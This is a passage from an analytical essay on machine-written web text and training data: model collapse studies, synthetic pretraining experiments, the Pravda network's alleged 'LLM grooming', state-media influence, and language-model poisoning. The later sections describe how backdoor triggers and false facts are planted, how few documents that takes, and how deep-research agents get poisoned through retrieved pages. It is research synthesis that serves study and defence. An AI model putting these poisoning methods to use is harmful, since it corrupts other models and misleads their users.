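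Accumulation seems closer to reality than replacement, because Common Crawl and the developers keep old text. It is unclear how much reliable human text will be added to it. In *FORTIFAI*, Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) tested a case between accumulation and replacement. At each stage they added new human text but had a model regenerate all the older text. The human share fell from 100% to about 15% over six stages, and they could not reliably observe collapse with fewer stages. This is similar to site owners using chatbots to rewrite their old pages, though real owners rewrite only some of them.

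### Does writing for search add another pressure?

Larger datasets reduce sampling errors but not a model's consistent preference for certain texts. Shabgahi and colleagues show this with a version of the bell-curve example. Because models tend to produce text to which they assign high probability, each round multiplies the spread by a fixed factor below 1. If the factor is 0.9, only 0.5% of the spread remains after 50 rounds, however large the sample. Their remedy is to ignore, during training, words that the model already predicts with high confidence. They report that models trained this way could take in more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing.

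Search also selects for certain kinds of text, because publishers copy whatever gets pages retrieved and cited. Tools such as FeatGEO automate this. None of the collapse models described above includes a retriever or publishers who respond to one. However, *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites other 2026 research showing that biased selection of samples can speed up collapse.

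A small extension of the bell-curve example suggests what these models might leave out. The curve now describes a feature that makes a page more likely to be retrieved, such as how closely its wording matches common questions. In each round, nine in ten new pages follow the whole curve, and one in ten imitates only the pages in its upper half. Each round ends with fitting a new curve to a sample so large that random error disappears.

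After 50 rounds, the variance has fallen by only 27%, but the mean has risen by 3.7 times the original standard deviation. The average page has more of the feature than 99.9% of the original pages did. A researcher who measured only the variance would miss this shift.

The shift is much smaller if people keep writing as before. When half of each round's pages come from the original curve, the mean settles less than a tenth of a standard deviation from where it started. Human-written pages limit the shift less if their writers also change them to suit retrievers, and a detector of machine-written text would not reveal that change.

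Whether the shift is harmful depends on which pages retrievers favour. Selection would improve the training data if they favoured accurate pages. But the *GEO* experiments favoured pages with statistics and quotations without checking them, and Yu and colleagues found that search-optimized pages displaced other sources while answers stayed about as accurate. Such selection could leave later models with good average scores but fewer independent sources and more unsupported figures. To test this, researchers would have to let a retriever choose among pages, have publishers imitate the chosen pages, and train each new model on the resulting text.

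## What happened when models were trained on synthetic web text?

Most of that theory describes models that learn from whatever earlier models produced. Developers who deliberately train on machine-written text choose what to generate and keep, and in most published experiments this training has helped. Content farms don't take this care, so these results may not carry over to their pages.

Deliberate synthetic data is text that a developer generates, selects and adds to training. Developers mainly make it by having a model write something new, such as a textbook chapter, from what it learned in training, or by having it rephrase an existing page and keep the information. Rephrasing spread in 2024 with the WRAP method and with Nemotron-CC, a corpus from Nvidia. Nvidia used prompts to turn web pages into question-and-answer pairs, lists of facts, condensed versions and Wikipedia-style articles.

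Three later studies tested such data in controlled experiments. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared rephrased pages with invented textbooks. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) presented DatologyAI's rephrasing method, BeyondWeb. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) varied the prompt, the rephrasing model, and the source pages.

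| Study | Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Synthetic share | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 100 million to 3 billion | Up to 200 billion | 0% to 100% | With one-third rephrased text, models reached the same accuracy in predicting text 5 to 10 times faster |
| DatologyAI | 1, 3 and 8 billion | 1 trillion for the smallest, 180 billion for the others | 40% | Average test score about 7 points above web text alone |
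| Niklaus and colleagues | Mostly 1.2 billion | 21 billion | Mostly 50% | Average test score of 14.3 to 15.3 with the study's four new formats, against 13.8 for the best web corpus |

### Rephrased pages and invented textbooks

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models. They started with unfiltered English pages from Common Crawl and used a small model, Mistral 7B, to produce three kinds of synthetic text. Two were rephrased pages, one in clear Wikipedia-like prose and the other as questions and answers. The third was textbook chapters on subjects suggested by keywords from the crawl. They then measured how well each model predicted text from a varied collection that included Wikipedia.

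Models trained only on rephrased pages did no better than models trained on the raw crawl, but mixtures of the two did much better than either. Textbooks were less useful, and on their own they gave notably worse results than the crawl. A model with a billion parameters overtook its crawl-only counterpart after about 20 billion tokens when textbooks made up a third of the training data, but stayed behind when they made up two-thirds.

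In a finer search with about 400 more models, the best share of Wikipedia-like text was consistently around 30%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and rose in larger ones.

Kang and colleagues say that the textbook results show patterns predicted by research on model collapse, while the results for rephrased text do not. The textbook results are weaker evidence of collapse than this suggests, because a model trained only on textbooks will be bad at predicting informal writing even if people wrote every textbook. The researchers also trained only one generation of models on synthetic text, so errors could not build up from one model to the next.

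The researchers also estimated how well each mixture would perform with unlimited data and model size. Every mixture that included synthetic text was estimated to outperform the crawl alone. This counts against the prediction that even a small synthetic share eventually makes a model worse than one trained on real text. But the estimate extrapolates a long way from models of at most 3 billion parameters, and the real text was an unfiltered crawl, so rephrasing may have helped mainly by cleaning it up.

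### Why rephrasing can help

Suppose a forum thread about a whistling boiler contains a greeting, three wrong guesses, several signatures and one reply with the correct cause, limescale. A model could rephrase the thread as a question with a two-sentence answer, which is a more useful format and has more information per word. If the developer picked this thread because it contained a good answer, that selection also improved the training data.

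DatologyAI tried to separate these effects by training billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each. Half of the training text was always the same set of high-quality web pages. The table shows the results of changing the other half.

| Other half of the training text | Average score on 14 tests |
|---|---|
| The same high-quality pages again | 45.5% |
| Random web pages | 45.6% |
| Summaries of the high-quality pages | 46.7% |
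| Random web pages, rephrased | 48.6% |
| High-quality pages, rephrased | 49.2% |
| BeyondWeb's full method | 50.4% |

Most of the benefit in this experiment came from rephrasing, not from choosing good sources. Rephrasing random pages added 3.0 points, and starting from better pages added another 0.6. Training on summaries, which mainly increase the information per word, scored 1.2 points higher than repeating the pages.

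In the headline comparison, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 63.7% when trained with BeyondWeb's text and 56.6% without it. Some of that gain came from selection, because BeyondWeb rephrased carefully selected pages while the web text in the comparison had little filtering. BeyondWeb's advantage over Nemotron-CC's synthetic text, which also came from selected pages, was smaller, at 2.6 points. DatologyAI, which developed BeyondWeb, sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in showing that the method works.

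Niklaus and colleagues, mostly at Hugging Face, reported that the format of synthetic text mattered considerably. Their models scored 15.3 when half the training text was pages rephrased as math problems, 14.8 with tables, 14.5 with FAQs and 14.3 with tutorials. Models trained with Wikipedia-style rephrasing scored 13.1, below the 13.8 for DCLM, the best ordinary web corpus they tested.

Some of that gain may come from practice with the kinds of questions on the tests. Tables raised the score on one reading-comprehension test by almost 19 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, from 9.3 to 7.7. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data that looks more like the test.

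The model that does the rephrasing can be small. Niklaus and colleagues found that, for most prompts, models with more than about a billion parameters brought no consistent improvement. Kang and colleagues got better results with an 8-billion-parameter rephraser than with a 3-billion one, but no further gain at 70 billion. This makes sense if the page supplies the facts and the model only has to reorganize them. A rephraser that relies on the page in this way can also repeat its errors in a clearer and more convincing form.

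### Variety matters more than neatness

Models trained on messy synthetic text can outperform those trained on tidy text. Niklaus and colleagues had two models of similar size, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2, turn web pages into math problems, and examined 1,000 outputs from each. Every output from Qwen 3 had a separate problem and solution, while only 68% of those from SmolLM2 included a complete solution. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text did better.

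The researchers blame what they call template collapse, in which a model produces nearly the same structure every time. Of the 1,000 outputs from Qwen 3, 115 opened with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. SmolLM2's training had also included rewriting, so variety may not be the whole explanation. Across a larger set of models, more consistent formatting was associated with slightly lower scores.

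Mixing in ordinary web pages is one way to add variety to the training text. Models trained only on tutorials scored 12.3, while those trained on an equal mix of tutorials and web pages scored 14.3. When math problems replaced the tutorials, the scores were nearly the same, at 15.2 without web pages and 15.3 with them.

The studies disagree about how much of the training text should be synthetic. Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores with 60% to 80% synthetic text, about twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. Niklaus and colleagues gave their models tests, while Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted text. Replacing web pages with math problems could easily improve test scores while making a model worse at predicting how people write.

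*It's All Training* (2026) trains a 600-million-parameter model entirely on a synthetic corpus called SYNTH. The model scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than matching models trained on Wikipedia or on educational PDFs. But training the Wikipedia model required repeating the same articles about 17 times, and neither comparison model was trained on ordinary web pages. In a direct comparison by Niklaus and colleagues, training on SYNTH gave a score of 10.0, while training on the web corpus DCLM gave 13.8. Small models can therefore learn a lot from synthetic text alone, but these results don't show that it can replace web text.

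### Would filler have the same effect?

Synthetic filler resembles this data in one way, since machines wrote both. It differs in several others.

| | Deliberate synthetic data | Filler on the web | What the difference predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Sampled from a wide range of pages | Whatever people search for | Many similar articles, each adding little |
| Facts | Usually taken from a source page | Often from the model's memory | Few new facts and some invented ones |
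| Format | Chosen because it helps in training | Headings, lists and questions that suit search engines | Some of the benefit of rephrasing may carry over |
| Generator | One known model | Many unknown models | Model size may matter little, but repeated templates could hurt |
| Share of the corpus | Adjusted by experiment | Unknown | Developers can't keep it near the best level |

The main advantage of filler as training data may be its format. The heating contractor's article on whistling boilers is already a tutorial, and many business sites publish lists of frequently asked questions. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, training on synthetic text in either format produced better results than training on the best ordinary web corpus.

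Kang's synthetic textbooks fairly closely resemble filler because the model that wrote them received a subject but no page to copy facts from, much like a chatbot that a content farm gives only a title. The textbooks helped in large enough training runs when they made up a third of the training text, but hurt when they made up two-thirds.

DatologyAI trained a model on 10 billion tokens of web text plus 10 billion tokens of continuations of that text written by another model. The trained model scored 46.2%, the same as a model trained on 20 billion tokens of real text. Repeating the first 10 billion tokens instead gave 45.5%. Continuations, like filler, contain whatever text is likely under the model that writes them, and here they were about as useful as the real text they replaced.

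Visokay and colleagues estimated that a quarter of crawled pages, and a third of English-only ones, contain machine-written text. If filler affects training as the textbooks and continuations did, a model trained on a corpus with a similar share of it would probably get much the same average scores as a model trained without it.

However, the researchers had advantages that a developer training on filler would not. Their textbook prompts stressed accuracy, and their continuations began from good pages. The model that wrote the continuations had also learned from far more text than the one being trained, so its output could add knowledge. A larger model trained in 2027 can learn much less from filler that an older chatbot wrote in 2024, except perhaps about format, and mistakes in the filler could still do harm.

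### Comparing different years of the web

Filler was spreading through Common Crawl by 2023, so any large effect should show up in models trained on newer crawls. While building FineWeb, Hugging Face trained two 1.8-billion-parameter models on each of 96 crawls, using a different random sample of 27 billion tokens for each model. The team then compared average test scores by crawl.

Hugging Face found that some web crawls produced much better models than others, and that the last few did well. It wondered whether machine-written text might explain this. It had no reliable way to detect such text, so it counted words and phrases that ChatGPT uses often, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their frequency stayed roughly constant until the spring of 2023, then rose steeply. Hugging Face concluded that machine-written text at least did not seem to do drastic harm.

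That conclusion is reasonable but narrow. The newest crawls dated from early 2024. If the machine-written share was growing by 4.6 percentage points a year, as Visokay and colleagues later estimated for that period, it had risen only about five points since early 2023. The sites in each crawl also change from year to year, so a newer crawl could score well because its human-written pages were better, even if its machine-written pages were useless. The team looked at changes in the most common addresses and at leaked test questions but found no clear explanation for the differences. It also warned that the result might not hold for much larger training runs.

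Hugging Face could repeat the comparison with crawls from 2025 and 2026, when the machine-written share was several times higher. Comparing two versions of the same crawl, one without the pages detected as machine-written, would isolate the effect of machine writing better than comparing years.

### Removing text that a detector flags

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trained models on synthetic web text at the scale of a web corpus. The closest is a much smaller one by Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. They trained two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Wikipedia articles, then had each generation of models write training text for the next.

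The first finding was that the damage depends heavily on the method used to select each word a model generates. The table shows perplexity on human-written articles (lower is better).

| Model and way of choosing words | First model | After nine more generations |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, random choice according to the model's probabilities | 13.4 | 14.8 |
| SmolLM2, search for the likeliest continuation | 13.4 | 88.9 |
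| GPT-2, random choice according to the model's probabilities | 29.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-2, search for the likeliest continuation | 29.3 | 78.1 |

The search method is beam search, which Shumailov and colleagues used in their *Nature* experiment. Drayson and colleagues call it unrealistic for this kind of open-ended writing. With ordinary random sampling, SmolLM2 barely deteriorated over nine generations, even though models had written half of every training passage.

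The researchers then mixed human and machine text without labels. A detector estimated how likely each passage was to be human-written, and the next model trained more often on passages with higher estimates. This prevented collapse, and it improved performance when there was enough human text. But telling Wikipedia passages from the output of two small models is much easier than telling human from machine text on the web, where dozens of models write on every subject and people edit the results.

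*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) tried screening whole collections of text using variety of vocabulary, rare phrases, and how much three small models' estimates of a text's predictability differed. In a small training test, machine-written text caused no measurable loss of accuracy, so the test could not show whether removing it would help. Removing more text than was machine-written risked making the model worse.

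No published training run appears to isolate the effect of text written for machine readers. For generative engine optimization (GEO), such a run would be fairly simple, because AutoGEO already produces an original and an optimized version of each page. Researchers could train one small model on each set and compare what the models learned. Crawler traps don't yet offer a natural experiment, because Zhang and colleagues found only one trap page among more than 443 million FineWeb documents, far too little to have a measurable effect.

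### How much junk can a model tolerate?

If large models can learn well despite bad text, much of the filler may not matter. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl, with and without standard filters. In the main comparison, which used a sample of 670 million tokens, small models did best with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with no filter.

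One reason is that filters leave little text. DCLM's full set of filters kept 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, which a model must train on repeatedly. The result therefore applies when computing power is plentiful and text is scarce. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, training without a filter would start to outperform training with one at about 10^30 computing operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs at the time. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) takes the middle position that filters are mainly useful for removing bad text, not for selecting a very small set of the best text.

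Mohri and colleagues also deliberately added junk to the training data, in one test using extra web pages with their word order scrambled. A 330-million-parameter model trained with these pages ended up better at predicting normal text than one trained without them, except with the largest amount of scrambled text. In that case, the model was still improving when training stopped. A scrambled page about France still puts "France" near "Paris", so the model can learn that the two are related.

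The researchers suggest that a large enough model learns to recognize junk and handle it separately. The benefit disappeared for the first word of a document, before the model had any evidence of whether the page was scrambled, which supports this explanation.

An invented statistic in a well-written filler article looks like a real one, so a model can't easily learn to treat it differently. Mohri and colleagues expect false statements to harm even large models. Enough pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France would teach a model the wrong capital.

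Researchers matched Common Crawl documents to test questions in four subjects. Pages that supported the right answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by at least 12 to 1 in each subject. But the crawls all dated from before 2023, and the researchers say it is unclear whether machine-written text will be harmful.

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) found much less tolerance when researchers continued training four language models on posts from Twitter/X. In the version of the experiment that defined junk as posts with high engagement, the score on a science reasoning test fell from 72.1 to 57.2 as the share of junk rose from 0% to 100%. The result is a warning about training a finished model on nothing but junk, which is quite different from scattering junk through a large corpus. It is also weak evidence about machine-written text, because the researchers sorted posts by engagement or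 quality, not by who wrote them.

### Is machine-written text less accurate?

The effect of filler on training therefore depends heavily on how often the filler is wrong. In the best available measurements of machine-written web text, Dolezal and colleagues found it more positive in tone and less varied in meaning than other text.

A model trained on more of this text might become more cheerful and less varied, although nobody has tested this directly. Developers could correct the tone in later stages of training, which use other data. Lost variety would be harder to restore if the missing subjects and viewpoints never entered the corpus.

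Dolezal and colleagues also compared monthly samples of pages from 2022 to 2025. Similarity of meaning and positive sentiment both rose with the share of machine-written text. Similarity of style, the number of outgoing links, the amount of repetition and the rate of false claims had no significant relationship with that share, though the rate of false claims was slightly lower in months with more machine-written text.

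The test for false claims was small. GPT-4o-mini extracted up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 people checked them against other sources. Each person checked five pages, with some overlap, so they covered at most 250 pages across 33 monthly samples. That is an average of fewer than eight pages and 40 claims a month. If one claim in 20 were false, a typical month would contain about two false claims, and a 50% increase, to three, would be very hard to distinguish from chance.

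The researchers counted a claim as false only if reliable evidence contradicted it. Claims with no evidence either way went into a separate category and did not raise the error rate, which would therefore miss many invented details. For example, a survey by "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group" helped a page about Swiss chocolate gain visibility in the first *GEO* experiments. A checker could search for that survey and find nothing to confirm or refute it.

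## Can publishers plant claims in future models?

An invented chocolate survey would hardly change a model's average test score, but that score is a poor guide to what the model has learned about one narrow subject. Ten pages on a subject that no other site covers could be a model's only source on that subject, whereas millions of filler articles about boilers may add little to what it has already learned.

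A data void is a topic on which few reliable pages exist. The term comes from research on search engines, which return whatever they can find on such a topic, however bad. Thomas Germain created a void when he invented his hot-dog contest, because nobody else had written about it. A void can affect a chatbot through retrieval, because the retriever has few pages to choose from, or through training, because the data contains little that contradicts a false page. True pages far outnumbered false ones on the common test subjects that Mohri and colleagues checked, but in a void false pages may outnumber true ones.

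### A news network with hardly any readers

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots in this way. It consists of about 150 pro-Russian websites, launched from April 2022 onwards and aimed at 49 countries. Almost all their content is republished from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. Viginum, a French government agency, traced the network to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

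In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a NewsGuard report, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) cite an estimate that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. The estimate, which appears in the full text reprinted by the AI Incident Database (2025), comes from the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit. Yet one of the English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the likely audience was AI models, and called the tactic "large language model (LLM) grooming".

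That is a reasonable inference, but low readership has other possible explanations. Viginum says the network also works to raise its search rankings, so it may have tried and failed to attract readers. It may also publish so much to impress whoever pays for it. The most direct statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The network has spread his false stories, but NewsGuard doesn't say that he runs it.

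### Why two audits found 33% and 5%

NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, questioned four chatbots a few weeks later and found a much lower rate.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
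| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different prompts | 45 | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the prompts. For each claim, NewsGuard used one neutral prompt, one that assumed the claim was true, and one that tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. Two-thirds of the prompts pushed the chatbot towards a false answer. Sadeghi told DW that neutral questions produced false answers too, but the published audit gives no separate rate for them.

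The scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

One of NewsGuard's prompts was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network. He had not, but six of the ten chatbots said he had. The later audit asked whether he had banned it, and none of the answers linked to a Pravda site, according to an appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025). The wording may not explain the whole difference, because NewsGuard had by then published its own correction, which added to the accurate information online about the story.

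Alyukov and colleagues used three kinds of prompt, and each prompt produced 32 answers.

| Prompts | Answers | Links to Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|
| Three about widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Five taken from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five about obscure details in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

We should expect this pattern if Pravda pages surface mainly where better sources are missing. But the sample is small, and nearly all the links came from one chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot.

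Most of the false answers may not have come from Pravda pages. In the later audit, only four of the 21 false answers cited a Pravda link. Google's Gemini gave about two-thirds of the false answers but hardly ever cited the network. In NewsGuard's audit, at least 95 of the roughly 151 false answers had no Pravda link either, though two of the ten chatbots it tested never give sources. NewsGuard says that 3.6 million Pravda articles are now "incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI, which goes far beyond its evidence that the chatbots cited 92 articles.

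Even a correct answer can make the network look respectable by citing it. In the later audit, 30 answers cited a Pravda site without using it to support the false claim, but only one of them explicitly called the site a source of disinformation. About a third presented the site's stories as one side of conflicting reports. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini used Pravda content without mentioning the network's ties to Russia, even when they also cited reports about those ties.

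Alyukov and colleagues treat data voids and grooming as competing explanations. They argue that a network trying to exploit voids would focus on obscure topics, whereas Pravda republishes everything. But a network that publishes about 10,000 articles a day will fill many voids without aiming at them. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as an attempt to target data voids, and *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) also argues that propaganda exploits these gaps, so the two sides agree on more than their headline figures suggest.

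The high rate in one audit and the low rate in the other are both weak evidence about whether the network has changed, or can change, any model's training. Both audits mostly tested chatbots that can search the web, and some of the claims were too recent for a model to have learned in training. For example, one chatbot cited a Pravda article from 20 February 2025 about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump, just two weeks before NewsGuard published its audit on 6 March.

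### Looking for propaganda in training data

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council think tank, reports that Common Crawl held 37 English-language articles from the Pravda network in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab says these will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That is too confident, because 40,000 pages is about 0.002% of the pages in a single crawl, and filters may remove many of them. But a few surviving pages could be enough to skew a model on a story that only the network covers.

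Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* reports a much larger count of nearly two million documents from "Pravda" domains in Common Crawl for 2024. But his yearly counts start in 2013, nine years before the network existed, and two-thirds of the documents are in Ukrainian or Slovak. Both languages have long-established newspapers with "Pravda" in their names, so the count probably includes a lot of ordinary journalism.

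DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned the Pravda pages because it used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of those pages existed. A base model continues whatever text it receives because it has not had the further training that turns it into a chatbot. DFRLab gave it the openings of older texts and checked whether it continued them word for word.

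| Text | What Common Crawl held | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| An article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian campaign called Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| News pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms | Pages with no article text, because the text loads through JavaScript | No |
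| Press releases that Glassbridge sites carried | Full text | Yes, in the examples reported |

Volume alone didn't decide the outcome. The 17 copies of the RT article may have helped the model reproduce it, and other sites may have republished it too. Reproducing an article from its opening is good evidence that the model saw the text in training. But it doesn't show that the model would make the same claim when asked about biological laboratories, and DFRLab didn't test that.

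The network's claims could also enter training data through other sites. In *“Pravda” Network*, CheckFirst counted more than 1,900 links to the network in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, which many developers use for training. If an editor adds a false claim and cites a Pravda page, blocking Pravda's own sites won't remove the claim. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model covering 34 European languages whose developers blocked the network's known domains, but they haven't tested whether this made the model's answers less biased.

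### State media and further training

Stronger evidence that publishers can influence models through training comes from China. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six related studies. In the first, the researchers searched CulturaX, an open training corpus, for five-word sequences that also appear in news that the Chinese state scripts or curates. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

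They then tested whether such text changes a model by training Llama 2, an older open model with 13 billion parameters, further on state-coordinated news and asking it about Chinese politics. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. We would expect about 50% if the training had made no difference. The effect carried over to other languages, especially those with similar writing systems.

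Commercial models show a pattern consistent with publishers influencing what models say. In 75.3% of comparisons, human judges found a model's answer in Chinese more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its answer in English. Across 37 countries, models also praised governments more in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

Of the six studies, only the further-training experiment tests cause and effect directly, and it trained the model on 6,400 documents in concentrated form. In ordinary training, those documents would be scattered among billions of others. The comparisons between languages can't separate the effect of state media from that of censorship, which also removes criticism from forums and blogs. The researchers acknowledge in Good Authority that none of their studies proves the claim alone. I find the studies persuasive together for China, though the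 size of the effect in commercial models remains uncertain.

Most of this news is written for people. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, told Princeton SPIA (2026) that states' efforts to shape public discussion can influence language models "sometimes unintentionally". A publisher can therefore influence models without writing for machines.

Voids can also grow when reliable publishers leave. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) identified state and public media in FineWeb. They found that outlets under government control supplied 39% of the English pages in this category in 2013 and 93% in 2025, while the category as a whole shrank from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages. Government-controlled outlets therefore grew only slightly, from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages, and the other outlets in the category fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%.

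| Share of all English pages in FineWeb | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government-controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent public media, such as the BBC | 0.22% | 0.01% |

The controlled outlets' share hardly grew, while the independent outlets' share fell almost to zero. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change since 2024 to publishers opting out of crawling. They applied 2025 ratings of government control to every year, but using 2022 ratings gives a similar trend, from 33% to 82%.

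The shares are much larger in languages with little text online. State and public media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual version, and 58.5% of those pages come from controlled outlets. Controlled outlets therefore supply about a tenth of all the Uyghur pages, which gives them far more influence over a model's training text in Uyghur than in English.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

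*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that a very small amount of text can plant a hidden trigger, which is a phrase that makes a model behave differently whenever it appears. In the main experiment, the behaviour was harmless, with the model writing gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

Researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

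The result is less strange given that the trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training data, so adding ordinary text does nothing to contradict the planted documents. But a claim about a real subject has to compete with existing pages on that subject, as this calculation shows.

| Existing pages on the subject | Planted share after adding 250 pages |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 50 | 83% |
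| 10,000 | 2.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% |

Some pages influence a model more than others, so the number of pages isn't all that matters. But the table shows why it should be much easier to attach a behaviour to a meaningless phrase than to teach a model that Copenhagen is the capital of France. The difficulty of planting a claim about a little-known company or an obscure event falls somewhere in between.

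In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers gave models further training on documents written to make a false fact seem true. The models typically began to accept the fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible facts needed more. Planting a false fact through an ordinary crawl would probably take more documents, because they would be less concentrated in the training data.

Too many planted documents may also visibly damage a model. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes a model that at first gave coherent arguments for a planted falsehood. After more exposure, it still recalled the falsehood, but its answers became repetitive and lost their logical structure.

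The 250-document result comes from Souly and colleagues, who planted triggers rather than beliefs and found that further training on clean text weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. DFRLab goes too far in citing the result as evidence that attackers can compromise a model's answers, and in saying that only a complete retraining can fix the damage. Anthropic, which took part in the research, says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behaviour.

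An outsider also has to get the documents into a corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on somebody else's page has about a 0.13% chance of being included. At that rate, getting 250 comments in would take about 190,000 attempts, which is too many to do by hand but possible with automation. A publisher whose own pages regularly pass the corpus's filters would need far fewer.

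### What this means for brands and authors

A small company's name is often a data void. If our trailer firm has an unusual name, its own website and press releases may make up most of the text about it in a model's training data. In DFRLab's tests, Llama correctly gave a company's phone number and web address when prompted with only the company's name, apparently because it had learned them from press releases. This is the closest I have found to a measured success through training alone, but it is a single example, and DFRLab wasn't running a marketing experiment.

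A model that has learned a firm's phone number won't necessarily recommend its products. Many reviews and competing brands' pages also address a question like "Which dog trailer should I buy?", so the firm's pages would be a small share of what the model had read on the subject. The firm would probably do better to make sure that basic facts, such as which trailers it sells and their weight limits, are correct and easy for crawlers to read. That would help customers even if no model learned those facts.

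Publishers can influence recommendations much more quickly through live search than through training data. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, simulated adding short promotional text to one page that AI research tools often retrieve. When the search returned the altered text, the tools mentioned the promoted name in 38% to 51% of their reports.

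The economist Tyler Cowen and the essayist Gwern Branwen have both said that they write partly for future AI models. They have an advantage over the trailer firm because other people quote and discuss them, which puts their ideas on many independent pages. A model can fairly easily learn what such an author thinks, since his name and any terms he has coined are rare elsewhere. Getting the model to adopt his views on free trade or ethics is much harder, because he competes with everyone else who has written about them. The Chinese experiment suggests that a large, consistent body of text can shift a model's attitude, but few essayists write 6,400 documents, and none can arrange for them all to come at the end of a model's training.

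Nobody seems to have published a success rate for text written to influence training. An experiment to measure it would be cheap but slow. Researchers could invent 200 harmless facts, such as the names of imaginary village choirs, and publish half of them on between one and 1,000 pages each, while keeping the other half private. Once developers released models trained on later crawls, the researchers could ask about all 200 facts with search turned off. Comparing the models' answers about the published and private facts would show how often planting works and how many pages it takes. Open base models would be best, but DFRLab notes that companies rarely release large ones, which is why it had to use a model about two generations old.

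## Can records of origin keep machine-written text out of training data?

Developers could deal with planted claims and filler more easily if they knew each page's provenance, meaning who or what produced the text, when, and from which sources. Ordinary quality filters assess only the wording. To establish provenance, a developer can check when an archive captured the page, run a detector, look for a watermark, read a label or rely on the site's reputation. All these methods miss some machine-written text, and most also discard a lot of human writing.

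### Using only old pages

The simplest method is to train only on pages archived before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Researchers already do this when they need text they can safely treat as human-written. *SlopShape* took 2,250 company blog posts from snapshots made between 2008 and 2022, and He and Govindan went back to 2014. The method takes almost no extra work because Common Crawl keeps its old archives.

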